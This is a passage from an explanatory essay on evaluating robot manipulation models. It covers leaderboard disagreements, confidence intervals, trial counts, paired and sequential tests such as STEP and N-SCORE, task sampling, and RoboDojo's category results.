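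The scores they collected show that models with nearly equal LIBERO scores can differ widely on another test suite. X-VLA scored 98.1 on LIBERO and VOTE scored 98.0, but on SimplerEnv X-VLA scored 84.0 and VOTE 58.3. A third model, RoboTron-Mani, was more than six points behind VOTE on LIBERO but slightly ahead of it on SimplerEnv, with 60.0. The two suites test different things, so their results needn't agree, but a reader who saw only the LIBERO scores would think that X-VLA and VOTE were equally good and that RoboTron-Mani was clearly worse than both.

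The second condition fails because most papers measure little besides success. Success rate appears in 98.3% of them, and 57.9% report nothing else. A robot that reaches its goal slowly or hits things on the way gets the same score as one that does the job well. That may not matter in a simulator where nothing else moves, but it matters a great deal near people or on a moving belt. Only 16.7% of the papers report confidence intervals, so readers of the rest can't see how much of a difference in scores might be luck.

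The third condition concerns real robots. Most teams test on their own hardware, with their own objects, reset procedures and definitions of success. Song and colleagues give the example of one laboratory that runs ten trials per task on a KUKA arm with red blocks, and another that runs one trial per task on a UR5 arm with blue toys. If each laboratory tests a different model and their success rates differ, nobody can tell from those rates which model is better. Song and colleagues accept such tests as evidence that a method can work on the reported hardware, but consider them weak evidence for ranking models across papers.

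On the fourth condition, the survey objects to treating simulated scores as evidence that a robot is ready for the real world. It gives a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.90 to 0.92 when researchers have carefully matched the simulator to a particular physical setup, and 0.5 to 0.7 when they haven't. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated scores tracked the real ones perfectly.) Even matched simulators are reliable only for scenes, objects and tasks similar to those they were matched to.

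This criticism of published research is persuasive, but it applies less well to the new evaluators, whose tests mostly appeared after the survey and don't all fail the same conditions. The best models still have plenty of room to improve on XDOF's Ember-0, unlike on the six-task test that Robocurve retired. PhAIL does better than most papers on the second condition because it measures more than success. Each evaluator also runs all its models under one procedure, so the third condition is a problem mainly when comparing figures from different evaluators.

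Song and colleagues write that a standardised test on physical robots allows models to be compared within its own protocol, although it doesn't show that the winner would be better elsewhere. They also deny that real robots automatically provide better evidence than simulation, because a hardware demonstration with few trials and vague criteria can be less informative than a controlled simulated test. Their survey supports the conclusion that a ranking may hold within one test, but that present practice gives little reason to extend it further.

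*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found a similar problem in another part of robotics. It reviewed 113 learning-based methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands and concluded that their results cannot be compared with one another. Ninety-eight of the papers define success, but no two define it the same way. In one paper, a grasp succeeds if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. In another, half a second in simulation is enough.

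Even the same number can mean different things in different papers. Many papers on turning an object in the hand copied OpenAI's tolerance of 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. A later paper required 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, so a cube that ends up 15 degrees off would pass under the first tolerance and fail under the second. In another paper, the researchers measure the error when the controller predicts that it has finished, which Abuelsamen says "makes the policy a judge of its own trial".

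Abuelsamen could find the number of trials behind a reported success rate in only 70 of the 113 papers. For the rest, a rate of 80% could mean four successes out of five or 80 out of 100. Slightly more than 70 papers may report their number of trials, because any figure that Abuelsamen missed counts as unreported. Abuelsamen's review proposes a protocol that includes how many trials a given confidence interval requires.

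Most of the robots in the 2026 rankings have simple grippers, so the review's counts don't describe them directly. Its main criticism still applies to comparisons of scores from different evaluators, such as the 97%, 41.2% and 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The new evaluators do better on trial counts, which most of them publish.

Paxton was unsure which model is best because the three leaderboards compared in the June post in It Can Think! ranked models differently. On RoboLab, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was first and π0.5 second, but DreamZero was second when only the complex tasks were counted. RoboArena had DreamZero near the top along with a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit, though the Spirit model's position was based on few comparisons. The MolmoSpaces results differed from both and included TiPToP, a system that plans its movements with the help of large pretrained models.

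Some of this disagreement arises because the leaderboards don't contain the same models (Spirit's was missing from RoboLab) and because MolmoSpaces covers a wider range of tasks, including some for mobile robots. Three accurate rankings could look just as inconsistent under these conditions. Paxton also noticed that older models, especially π0.5, stayed near the top for much longer than old language models do, which is unlikely to be chance. He suggests that this is because π0.5 learned from tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data, which many newer rivals haven't been able to collect. Paxton also raises the possibility that tests like RoboArena are instead too easy to show what newer models can do.

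Six months later, Paxton sounded more hopeful about testing but no surer about the results. On 4 December, in *Some notes on robot evaluations*, Paxton (2026) announced a new post, *Robotics Evaluation Is Changing Fast*. According to its subtitle, models are getting much better and are "enabling new types of evaluations", but Paxton still writes in the opening lines that "it’s so hard to get a good signal on what’s actually working". Besides the problem raised in June, that leaderboards ranked different models first, Paxton was now concerned that testing is slow, the bottleneck Jason Ma had described.

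### Many thin comparisons can rank models together

The June post's subtitle was "There remains no chatbot arena for robotics". Chatbot Arena is a website where people give the same request to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models using a very large number of votes, because a single vote is weak evidence. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with robots in *RoboArena*, where volunteers at seven universities test pairs of models without knowing which is which.

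Atreya and colleagues argue that only the two models being compared need to face the same conditions. The next comparison can take place in another laboratory, with a different task, and still count. Researchers normally try to make every test identical, which limits them to a few tasks in a few scenes, because nobody can reproduce the same lighting, camera angles and object positions in dozens of places. In the approach Atreya and colleagues propose, variety is an advantage, since a model has to do well in many settings to reach the top.

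They see other benefits too. No one laboratory can easily swing the ranking, because evaluators don't know which models they are testing. Evaluators can also choose harder tasks as models improve, so the test should saturate more slowly than a fixed set of tasks. The approach depends on models that can work in a new place without further training. An earlier attempt to combine results from several institutions stayed small because the models had to be retrained for each new institution and task.

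Atreya and colleagues tested whether pooled comparisons rank models accurately. They built a reference ranking by running seven models on every task the volunteer evaluators had chosen, for 4,284 trials in total. For the same number of trials, the pooled comparisons came closer to that reference than conventional testing at one site did. This is good evidence that a sample of paired comparisons can recover the ranking that exhaustive testing would give. It doesn't establish that the evaluators chose the right tasks, because the reference ranking used the same ones. A model fine-tuned for a single warehouse job might do badly in RoboArena and still be the best choice for that job.

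Playground applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Its combined rating, the Robot Intelligence Index, assumes that two models never tested against each other can still be compared through the rivals they have in common. From these ratings, Playground estimates odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of GPT-6.2 Astra outscoring π0, the best model in the index in October 2024. It also calculates that the leading model's odds of outscoring π0 have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before that.

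The best evidence that such ratings are meaningful is their correlation with coding benchmarks. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between a model's robot rating and its results on 13 coding benchmarks. Coding skill should help a coding agent control a robot, and ratings that were mostly noise would be unlikely to correlate so strongly with tests that involve no robots. The correlation supports the broad order of the language models, but it is weaker evidence for the order of two adjacent models and no evidence for the ratings of VLAs, which don't write code.

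The claim about speed has weaker support. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days, which on Playground's scale multiplies the odds by about five. The odds increased a little more than ninefold over the full three months, so most of the acceleration comes from two models. Playground published its ratings six days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, when few evaluators had had time to test it. The index also includes models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, that have results on only one robot benchmark, so their results can't be pooled across benchmarks.

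A high rating also doesn't mean that a robot usually succeeds. Playground reports that the top language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. It also projects that the figure could rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but those two releases are little evidence for such a large increase. The ranking could be right even if the forecast turned out badly wrong.

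### Where the views disagree

The disagreement is about five questions. For each view, the table gives the answers needed to support rankings or, for the sceptics, to reject them.

| Question | Small tests are informative | Present comparisons can't rank models | Many comparisons can rank models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 10 to 20 trials per task enough? | Yes, because the important gaps are large | No, because the best models are too close | Not in one test, but luck evens out over many |
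| Can a few tasks stand for many? | Yes, for any claim beyond the tasks tested | No | No, but tasks from many sources can |
| Does the test measure the model? | Yes, if every model gets the same robot and a fair harness | No, the laboratory's setup affects the result too much | Yes, if differences in setup even out |
| Are the results honest and hard to manipulate? | Yes, because everything depends on one evaluator | Either answer will do | Yes, or at least no one party can sway the total |
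| Does pooling help? | It isn't necessary | No, because the scores measure different things | Yes, if enough models appear in several tests |

The sceptics have the easiest position to defend, because failing any one of the survey's four conditions is enough to undermine a ranking. Even an honest, careful evaluator can rank the models wrongly by choosing the wrong tasks. People who trust small tests can make their position easier to defend by claiming less. If Robocurve says only that Astra beat Fable 5.1 at putting a block in a bowl, it needs enough trials and a fair test, but it doesn't have to show that this task represents other tasks.

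Supporters of pooling cannot narrow their claim as easily, because their method is meant to produce a general ranking. Pooling works only if different tests have different errors. Bad luck on one robot and good luck on another tend to cancel, but a bias that every test shares will remain however many results are pooled. Paxton described both RoboLab and RoboArena as consisting largely of pick-and-place tasks. Combining them would measure that skill more precisely, but might give very little information about how well a model can fold a shirt.

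## How many trials it takes to tell two models apart

Ten or 20 trials per task are enough for some comparisons and far too few for others, depending on how much the models' success rates differ. A measured success rate is only an estimate. A model that succeeds 60% of the time in the long run might succeed in 9 of one set of 20 trials and 15 of the next, because the object starts in a slightly different place each time and many models choose their movements partly at random. Statisticians call this variation *sampling error* and can calculate how large it is likely to be.

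### The uncertainty in one success rate

The usual measure of sampling error is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a true success rate p and n independent trials, it is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a success rate of p = 0.6 measured over n = 20 trials, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

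Nobody knows the true rate, so an evaluator has to work backwards from the measured one to a confidence interval. Abuelsamen uses the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

(2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)) ÷ (2(n + z²))

Here p is the measured rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the formula becomes

(27.84 ± 9.41) ÷ 47.68

which gives 39% and 78%. The same 12 successes could therefore come from a model that usually fails or from one that succeeds nearly four times in five. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

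For 20 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. The simpler textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give an interval of zero width at 100%, even though 20 trials can't prove that a robot never fails.

Abuelsamen calculates how many trials it takes to estimate a model's success rate when it succeeds about half the time, the case that needs the most trials. An interval of plus or minus 20 percentage points takes 21 trials, 10 points takes 93, and 5 points takes 381. Among the papers on robot hands that stated a number of real trials per task or condition, the most common number was 10. Five successes in 10 trials give an interval from 24% to 76%.

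### Testing a published gap

Robocurve's September test gives strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than Fable 5.1 at the block task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, for a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 99%, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8 of 20, for an interval of 22% to 61%. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large in only about 4 of every 10,000 such tests. The puzzle result is much less informative. Each model succeeded twice, for an interval of 3% to 30%, so one could be several times as good as the other.

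Comparing intervals by eye can mislead, though. In the simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Their intervals, 51% to 70% and 34% to 53%, overlap slightly, which might suggest that the test failed to separate them. The better method is to divide the gap by its own standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

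z = 0.18 ÷ 0.0695 = 2.6

If two models were equally good, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and beyond 2.6 about 1% of the time. Astra did better by the usual 5% standard, but the size of the gap is far less certain, since its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 32 points.

Fable 5.2 had 43 successes and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41, which gives a z of 0.3. Equally good models would differ by at least this much in more than three quarters of tests this size. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 12 points in Sol's favour to 16 in Fable's, so the test doesn't establish that either model is better or that they are equal. If their true success rates were 43% and 41%, an evaluator would need about 9,500 trials of each model to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

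Some researchers prefer to calculate the probability that the model with the lower observed success rate is actually better. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, did this for two policies that flipped a pancake and served it on a plate. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that every success rate was equally likely before seeing the results, they calculated a 0.11 probability that the second policy was better. With the same percentages but ten times as many trials, that probability would be close to zero, which is one reason they tell researchers to publish counts as well as percentages.

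### How many trials a gap needs

An evaluator planning a test has to guess the models' true success rates and set limits on two kinds of error. By convention, the limits are a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the models are equal and a 20% chance of missing a real gap (80% statistical power).

Suppose the true rates are 60% and 70%. To count as significant, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if both models had the average rate of 65%. But the measured gap will itself vary around the true 10 points. In one test out of five, it will fall short by more than 0.84 standard errors. For the test to succeed in the other four, the true gap must be at least as large as the two margins together. Writing p̄ for the average rate and solving for n gives

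n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = [1.96 × 0.6745 + 0.84 × 0.6708]² ÷ 0.01 = 356

That is 356 trials for each model, or 712 in all. Running Astra on a real two-armed robot cost $5 a trial, according to Toloka's report. At that rate, testing two such models on a single task would cost about $3,560 before wages.

| True success rates | Gap in points | Trials needed for each model |
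|---|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 5 | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | 10 | 356 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 | 93 |
| 40% and 70% | 30 | 42 |
| 30% and 70% | 40 | 24 |
| 20% and 80% | 60 | 10 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A 60-point gap needs about 10 trials per model, or about 13 with an exact test, which is better suited to small samples. People who trust small tests and people who dismiss them can therefore both be right, if the first group is thinking of 60-point gaps and the second of 10-point gaps.

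### Giving both models the same scenes

Some of the luck in a comparison comes from which starting scenes each model gets. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies on five starting positions of the shirt, testing each policy five times per position. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both succeeded every time on three of the positions, so the difference came entirely from the other two, where one policy succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the other in 5. If one policy had been tested mostly on easy positions and the other mostly on hard ones, the first would have looked far better.

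In a paired comparison, both models attempt each scene. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, ignores the scenes where both succeed and the scenes where both fail, because neither kind favours either model. It looks only at the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each should win about half of these, like heads and tails. With b scenes won by A and c won by B,

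z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point gap takes 93 trials per model without pairing, but only 57 matched pairs, assuming the models disagree on 30% of scenes. The better model would then win 25% of the scenes and the other 5%, or about 14 and 3 out of 57, which gives a z of 2.7. If the models disagreed on only 20% of scenes, 37 pairs would be enough. If they disagreed on 50%, as would be expected for models with unrelated results and success rates of 50% and 70%, it would take 96 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of trials.

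As Abuelsamen acknowledges, published papers don't report how often models disagree, so the 30% is a guess. Each pair also consists of two trials, so pairing only reduces the total from 186 trials to 114. Still, pairing takes little work beyond putting objects back in the same places, which laboratories can do by laying a photograph of the original scene over the live camera image.

To use McNemar's test, readers need the result of every trial, because the totals don't show how often two models got different results on the same scene. Suppose Artificial Analysis gave every model the same 100 scenes. Astra's total of 61 and Fable 5.2's total of 43 would be consistent with the two models disagreeing on 30 scenes, which gives a z of 3.3, or on 52 scenes, which gives a z of 2.5.

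### Stopping once the answer is clear

Planning a test around a guessed gap is awkward, because the gap is what the evaluator wants to find out. With an ordinary test, the evaluator can't safely avoid the guess by running 20 trials, checking the result, and adding more if it is inconclusive. This is a form of *p-hacking*, because each extra check gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false winner from 5% to about 14%.

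Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, offer a test called STEP that allows for the repeated checks. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable chance of a false winner, say 5%, and a maximum number of trials, say 50 for each model. A computer then works out which pairs of success totals justify stopping at each point in the test. It calculates how often each pair of totals would arise by luck if the models were equally good, and repeats this for many different success rates. The permitted risk rises by 0.1 percentage points at each of the 50 points, reaching 5% at the last, and the computer marks as many totals as possible for stopping without exceeding that limit.

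All this happens before the robot moves. During the test, the evaluator runs one trial of each model, looks up the totals so far, and either declares a winner or carries on. If the trials run out first, the test ends without a decision.

Snyder and colleagues tried this on two-armed robots. They compared an early version of a policy with a later one on towel folding, and the two succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have detected the difference after 19. They also tested one policy on wiping up a spill, where it succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones. STEP needed 8 trials in each condition to detect that difference. Raising the maximum from 50 trials to 500 increased the trials needed only from 19 to 23 and from 8 to 13, so setting a generous limit adds few trials.

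Small gaps still took many trials. In 100 trials each, two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, placed a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, respectively. STEP could not separate them, nor could it separate Octo's 68% from the 59% it scored with more distracting objects present. Snyder and colleagues estimate that either comparison would need a limit of about 500 trials. Their widely quoted reduction of "up to 32%" in the number of trials is relative to earlier sequential tests. STEP used nearly three quarters fewer trials than a fixed 500 simulated trials on each of three tasks, because one of the gaps was obvious after 36 trials.

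STEP works only when each trial is a success or a failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, scored from 0 to 1, the total changes by this factor:

1 + ξ × (new model's score − old model's score)

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly one pair can move the total, and the method sets it using earlier trials only. The test stops in favour of the new model when the total reaches 1 divided by the permitted error, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the new model is no better, the factor averages at most 1, so the total does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

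If ξ stays at 0.5, the total grows by half each time the new model succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such results in a row would end the test. When both models fail, success-or-failure scoring leaves the total unchanged. With partial credit, the total still grows by a quarter if the new model scores 0.75 for its failed attempt and the old one scores 0.25.

Giving partial credit reduces the number of trials needed. On one set of simulated tasks, a fixed design used 2,000 trials, STEP would have used 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit would have used 598, 70% fewer than the fixed design. On real robots, the numbers were 500, 376 and 286, a reduction of 43%. For cutting an apple, 50 real trials per model were not enough to show which had the higher success rate, but with partial credit, 29 were enough to tell the models apart. Most of the reduction came from partial credit rather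 than N-SCORE itself, since an older sequential method that also accepts partial credit needed 604 trials in simulation and only 260 on real robots.

Partial credit changes what the comparison measures. N-SCORE could quickly favour a robot that does most of every job but never finishes one, so an evaluator who wants to know which model finishes more jobs still has to count finished jobs.

Early stopping also distorts the measured success rates, because a test tends to stop when the leading model has been lucky. Abuelsamen therefore advises against reporting a Wilson interval for such a test. The right substitute is a *confidence sequence*, a wider interval that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

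### When trials share a setup

Every formula so far assumes independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Robot tests often violate this assumption. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials across four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight further trials on the same positions. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about twice in a thousand cases. If they had tested one model before the reorganisation and another after it, the difference in results would have mainly reflected the change in the laboratory, even over thousands of trials.

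They recommend alternating the models within one session without telling the scorer which model is running. They also recommend writing detailed success criteria in advance and having someone who didn't write them do the scoring, because that exposes gaps in the wording. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup back on the table and tip it over, two scored the trial as a failure and one as a success.

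Trials can also affect each other directly. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from Holiday Robotics, describes a simulated benchmark of factory work in which nobody resets the scene between jobs. A part that the robot misplaces can get in the way of the next job, so one failure may lead to another. This is realistic, but 100 consecutive jobs can provide much less information than 100 independent trials.

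If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective number of independent trials. For example, twenty trials in four sessions of five, with a correlation of 0.2 within each session, give about as much information as 11 independent trials.

The simulated humanoid results have this problem because all ten trials of a task start from the notes the model wrote while practising. A correlation of 0.1 between trials of the same task would reduce the z for Astra against Fable 5.2 from 2.6 to 1.9, which is not significant at the 5% level. But the plain formula also exaggerates the role of luck, because it treats all 100 trials as equally uncertain, when Astra succeeded every time on four tasks and never on the laundry. If only the other five tasks involved luck, the standard error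 of Astra's total would be at most about 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 from the formula. Artificial Analysis could find out which effect is larger by letting each model practise several times from scratch.

### Many models at once

A 5% risk of a false winner applies to one planned comparison, but leaderboards make many. Abuelsamen gives the example of 12 methods tested on seven measures, which produces 84 confidence intervals. About four of those should miss the true value even if nobody makes a mistake.

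Luck can also produce a convincing leaderboard when the models are equally good. If ten models all had a true success rate of 50% and each got 20 trials, the best and worst would differ by about 34 points on average. Someone who then ran a statistical test on just those two results, as if they were the only models in the study, would often find a "significant" gap.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. The three leading models in the humanoid test form three pairs, so z must exceed 2.4, and Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 meets that threshold. But the test apparently covered nine models, which makes 36 pairs and raises the threshold to 3.2. Neither Astra's lead over Fable nor its slightly larger lead over Sol reaches that. The correction is conservative, and a reader who planned to compare only Astra and Fable before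 seeing the results could fairly ignore it, but a reader who picked out Astra because it came first still needs it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the large Toyota Research Institute study that Rivière and Denain cited, presents such results well. It gives each model one or more letters, and the test could not separate models that share a letter. A leaderboard with letters would look less exciting than one with ranks from 1 to 9, but readers would be less likely to mistake a tie for a win.

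With enough trials, a test can separate several models even after the correction. The N-SCORE paper compared four models using data from RoboArena. N-SCORE separated every pair with 1,419 trials in total. The older partial-credit method used 1,881 trials and couldn't separate two of the models, even after 641 trials of each.

### Scores near 100%

As models improve, the remaining differences become harder to measure and, in some jobs, more important. *HolidayFactory 1.0* gives the example of two robots that complete 95% and 99% of their jobs. If the jobs are independent, the first robot completes 20 in a row 36% of the time and the second 82% of the time. Detecting this 4-point gap in success rates takes about 284 trials per model. With only 20 trials each, the most likely result is one failure for the first robot and none for the second.

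A perfect score in a small number of trials is weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. Ruling out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent trials without a failure.

The Toyota team tried to make its tasks hard enough that models would succeed about half the time. Sampling error is largest at that rate, but the models also have more room to differ. If two models both succeed nearly every time, their success rates can differ by only a few points, even if one model is much more capable. Some of the team's tasks turned out much easier or harder than intended, which suggests that even experienced evaluators can't reliably set the difficulty in advance.

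### What 10, 20 and 100 trials can show

The table gives the gap in success rates that a test would detect four times out of five when one model is above 50% and the other is below. It assumes independent, unpaired trials and a single comparison. For 10 and 20 trials, the higher figure is for exact tests.

| Trials for each model | 95% interval if half the trials succeed | Gap the test would usually detect |
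|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 60 to 70 points |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 43 to 48 points |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | about 30 points |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | about 20 points |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | about 14 points |

Ten trials can do little more than distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. Twenty can establish a gap as large as the 55 points between Astra and Fable 5.1 on Robocurve's block task. With 100, an evaluator can usually detect a 20-point gap but will miss a 10-point gap more often than not. Pairing and sequential testing reduce the number of trials needed, but 20 are still too few to detect a 10-point gap.

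A benchmark's total score can support stronger conclusions than its results on single tasks because it combines all the trials. XDOF's Ember-0 had only 30 trials per task but 480 per model, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 21.6 points over its predecessor is far too large to be sampling error. In the Toyota study, which ran 200 simulated trials per task, the fine-tuned general model beat single-task models on only 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, but it was clearly ahead across all 16 tasks combined.

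Small tests can also show how models fail. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray and succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, which is no evidence of a difference. But one policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it in six trials, while the other picked it up in all 20 and failed only afterwards, by putting it in the wrong place or moving away from the tray. A gap of six failures to none would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. They noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it would be more useful to an engineer than the two success rates.

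Small tests are most misleading when evaluators report only the gaps that look significant. With 20 trials per model and success rates near 50%, a gap has to reach about 35 points to pass the usual significance test. If the true gap is 10 points, any significant result must therefore exaggerate it at least threefold or show the wrong model ahead. The Toyota team warned, in a passage that Abuelsamen quotes, that many robotics papers may well be "measuring statistical noise" because their tests have too little power. That warning applies to the new evaluators' rankings of models a few points apart, though not to their largest gaps.

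## Whether a few tasks can stand for many

More trials give a more precise measure of the gap between two models, but only on the tasks tested. In Robocurve's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 55 percentage points at putting a block in a bowl and tied with it at fitting a puzzle piece. Another thousand trials of those two tasks would not show which model is better at hanging up a mug. To draw a conclusion about household jobs in general, one has to treat the tasks, like the trials, as a sample from a larger set.

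### Two sources of error

Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B on T tasks, with n trials of each model on each task. On any one task, A has some true lead over B, which may be negative. These leads differ from task to task, and σ is their standard deviation. The measured lead on a task also contains luck from the trials. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the variance of that luck is v ÷ n, where

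v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

Averaging over T independent tasks divides both variances by T, so the variance of the average lead is

σ² ÷ T + v ÷ (T × n)

The number of trials per task, n, appears only in the second term, so running more trials on the same tasks does not change the first term.

Take a budget of 120 trials per model, a σ of 0.30, and success rates near 50%, so that v is 0.5. With six tasks and 20 trials on each, the variance is

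0.09 ÷ 6 + 0.5 ÷ 120 = 0.0150 + 0.0042 = 0.0192

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.138. With 60 tasks and two trials on each, the variance is

0.09 ÷ 60 + 0.5 ÷ 120 = 0.0015 + 0.0042 = 0.0057

and the standard error is 0.075. To get a 95% margin, one would normally multiply by 1.96, but that figure assumes that the evaluator knows σ. In practice the evaluator has to estimate it from the tasks in the test, and six tasks give a poor estimate. Student's t distribution allows for this by raising the multiplier to 2.57 for six tasks, compared with 2.00 for 60. The margins come to 36 and 15 points.

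| Tasks | Trials per task for each model | 95% margin on the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 36 points |
| 12 | 10 | 24 points |
| 20 | 6 | 19 points |
| 30 | 4 | 17 points |
| 60 | 2 | 15 points |

For a claim about only those six tasks, the first term drops out and the margin is about 13 points. A 25-point lead would be solid evidence that A is better on those tasks, but inconclusive about the wider set they came from. Even with unlimited trials on the six tasks, the margin for the wider set would be 31 points.

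Running two trials on each of 60 tasks is rarely practical, because adding a task takes much more work than adding a trial. Someone has to find the objects and write the scoring rules, and a VLA often needs demonstrations too. *RoboDojo* collected 100 demonstrations for each of its real tasks. Coding agents usually need none, so broad tests take less work to set up for them. Most of the benefit comes from the first 20 tasks anyway. Going from six tasks to 20 cuts the margin by 17 points, and the next 40 tasks cut it by only four more.

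The result depends heavily on σ, and 0.30 is only an assumption. If A's lead varied by 10 points from task to task, the margins would be 20 points for six tasks and 13 for 60. XDOF's Ember-0 gives some idea of how much results vary between tasks in practice. According to 量子位, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 80 points over its predecessor at picking up bread with tongs, but an average of 21.6 across all 16 tasks. Even if it had gained the same amount on each of the other 15 tasks, the measured gains would have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

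An evaluator with results for every task can skip the two-part formula and divide the standard deviation of the measured leads by √T, because those leads already include the chance variation from the trials. If the standard deviation on Ember-0 were 30 points, the margin on the average gain would be about 16 points. GPT-6.2 Astra would still be ahead, so its lead over its predecessor would probably hold on similar tasks, provided that XDOF's 16 tasks are much like a random selection of them.

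### How tasks get into a test

That proviso is hard to satisfy. The formula assumes that the evaluator draws tasks at random from a defined set, such as every job in a hotel laundry. Evaluators usually choose tasks that are practical to run. The *RoboDojo* paper says that hardware cost, running time, the work of resetting and safety all limited its choice of real tasks. These limits are sensible but tend to exclude slow, messy and dangerous jobs, on which models may well compare differently. A precise result from sixty tabletop tasks may therefore be a misleading guide to how models perform at housework.

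An evaluator can also divide the set of tasks into categories and sample from each. This often gives a more accurate average than drawing from the whole set at once, but it still requires a list of tasks to draw from.

Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test that opened to the public on 28 November 2026, comes closer than most to having one. Its team started from O*NET, a database of occupations, and an Anthropic report on which work robots could do. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes how the team narrowed these to 5,070 candidate tasks, then used staff handbooks, recipes, equipment manuals and videos of people at work to turn short job descriptions into full assignments. The article doesn't describe a random draw from the 5,070. Even a random draw would count a task done once a month as much as one done all day, unless the team weighted tasks by the time workers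 spend on them.

### What RoboDojo tests

*RoboDojo* takes the approach of covering separate abilities on purpose. Its 42 simulated tasks, all for a pair of ARX X5 arms, fall into five categories:

- *Generalisation* (12 tasks) tests whether a model can still do a job when the background, lighting, clutter and objects change.
- *Memory* (6 tasks) requires information that is no longer in view. In one task, the robot sees an object pass on a conveyor and must later pick out a matching one.
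- *Long-horizon* tasks (8) have several steps that depend on one another, such as sorting a number of objects.
- *Precision* (8 tasks) includes jobs such as putting tubes into narrow holes.
- *Open* tasks (8) combine skills from the training data in ways that the training data never showed.

The team trained 30 models, including π0.5 and MolmoAct 2, on the same data, with 100 demonstrations for each task outside the open category. The team then ran 150 trials per task for most models, 50 for each of three separately trained copies. The published results cover models built for robots and date from 3 July 2026, two months before GPT-6 Astra.

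The table gives the success rates of the four models with the highest averages. Skilled people operating the simulated robot by remote control averaged 76%, so the tasks are difficult but possible.

| Model | Generalisation | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
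| π0.5 | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| X-VLA | 6.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

Each of the four models leads at least one category. Some of these leads are small enough to be luck, such as X-VLA's over Spatial Forcing on precision, and the top three are nearly tied on long-horizon tasks. But X-VLA beat Hy-Embodied by four points on precision, in 1,200 trials each, and lost to it by more than eight on memory, in 900 trials each. Luck can hardly explain both results. A laboratory that tested only one of these two categories would have reached a different conclusion about which model was better depending on the category it chose.

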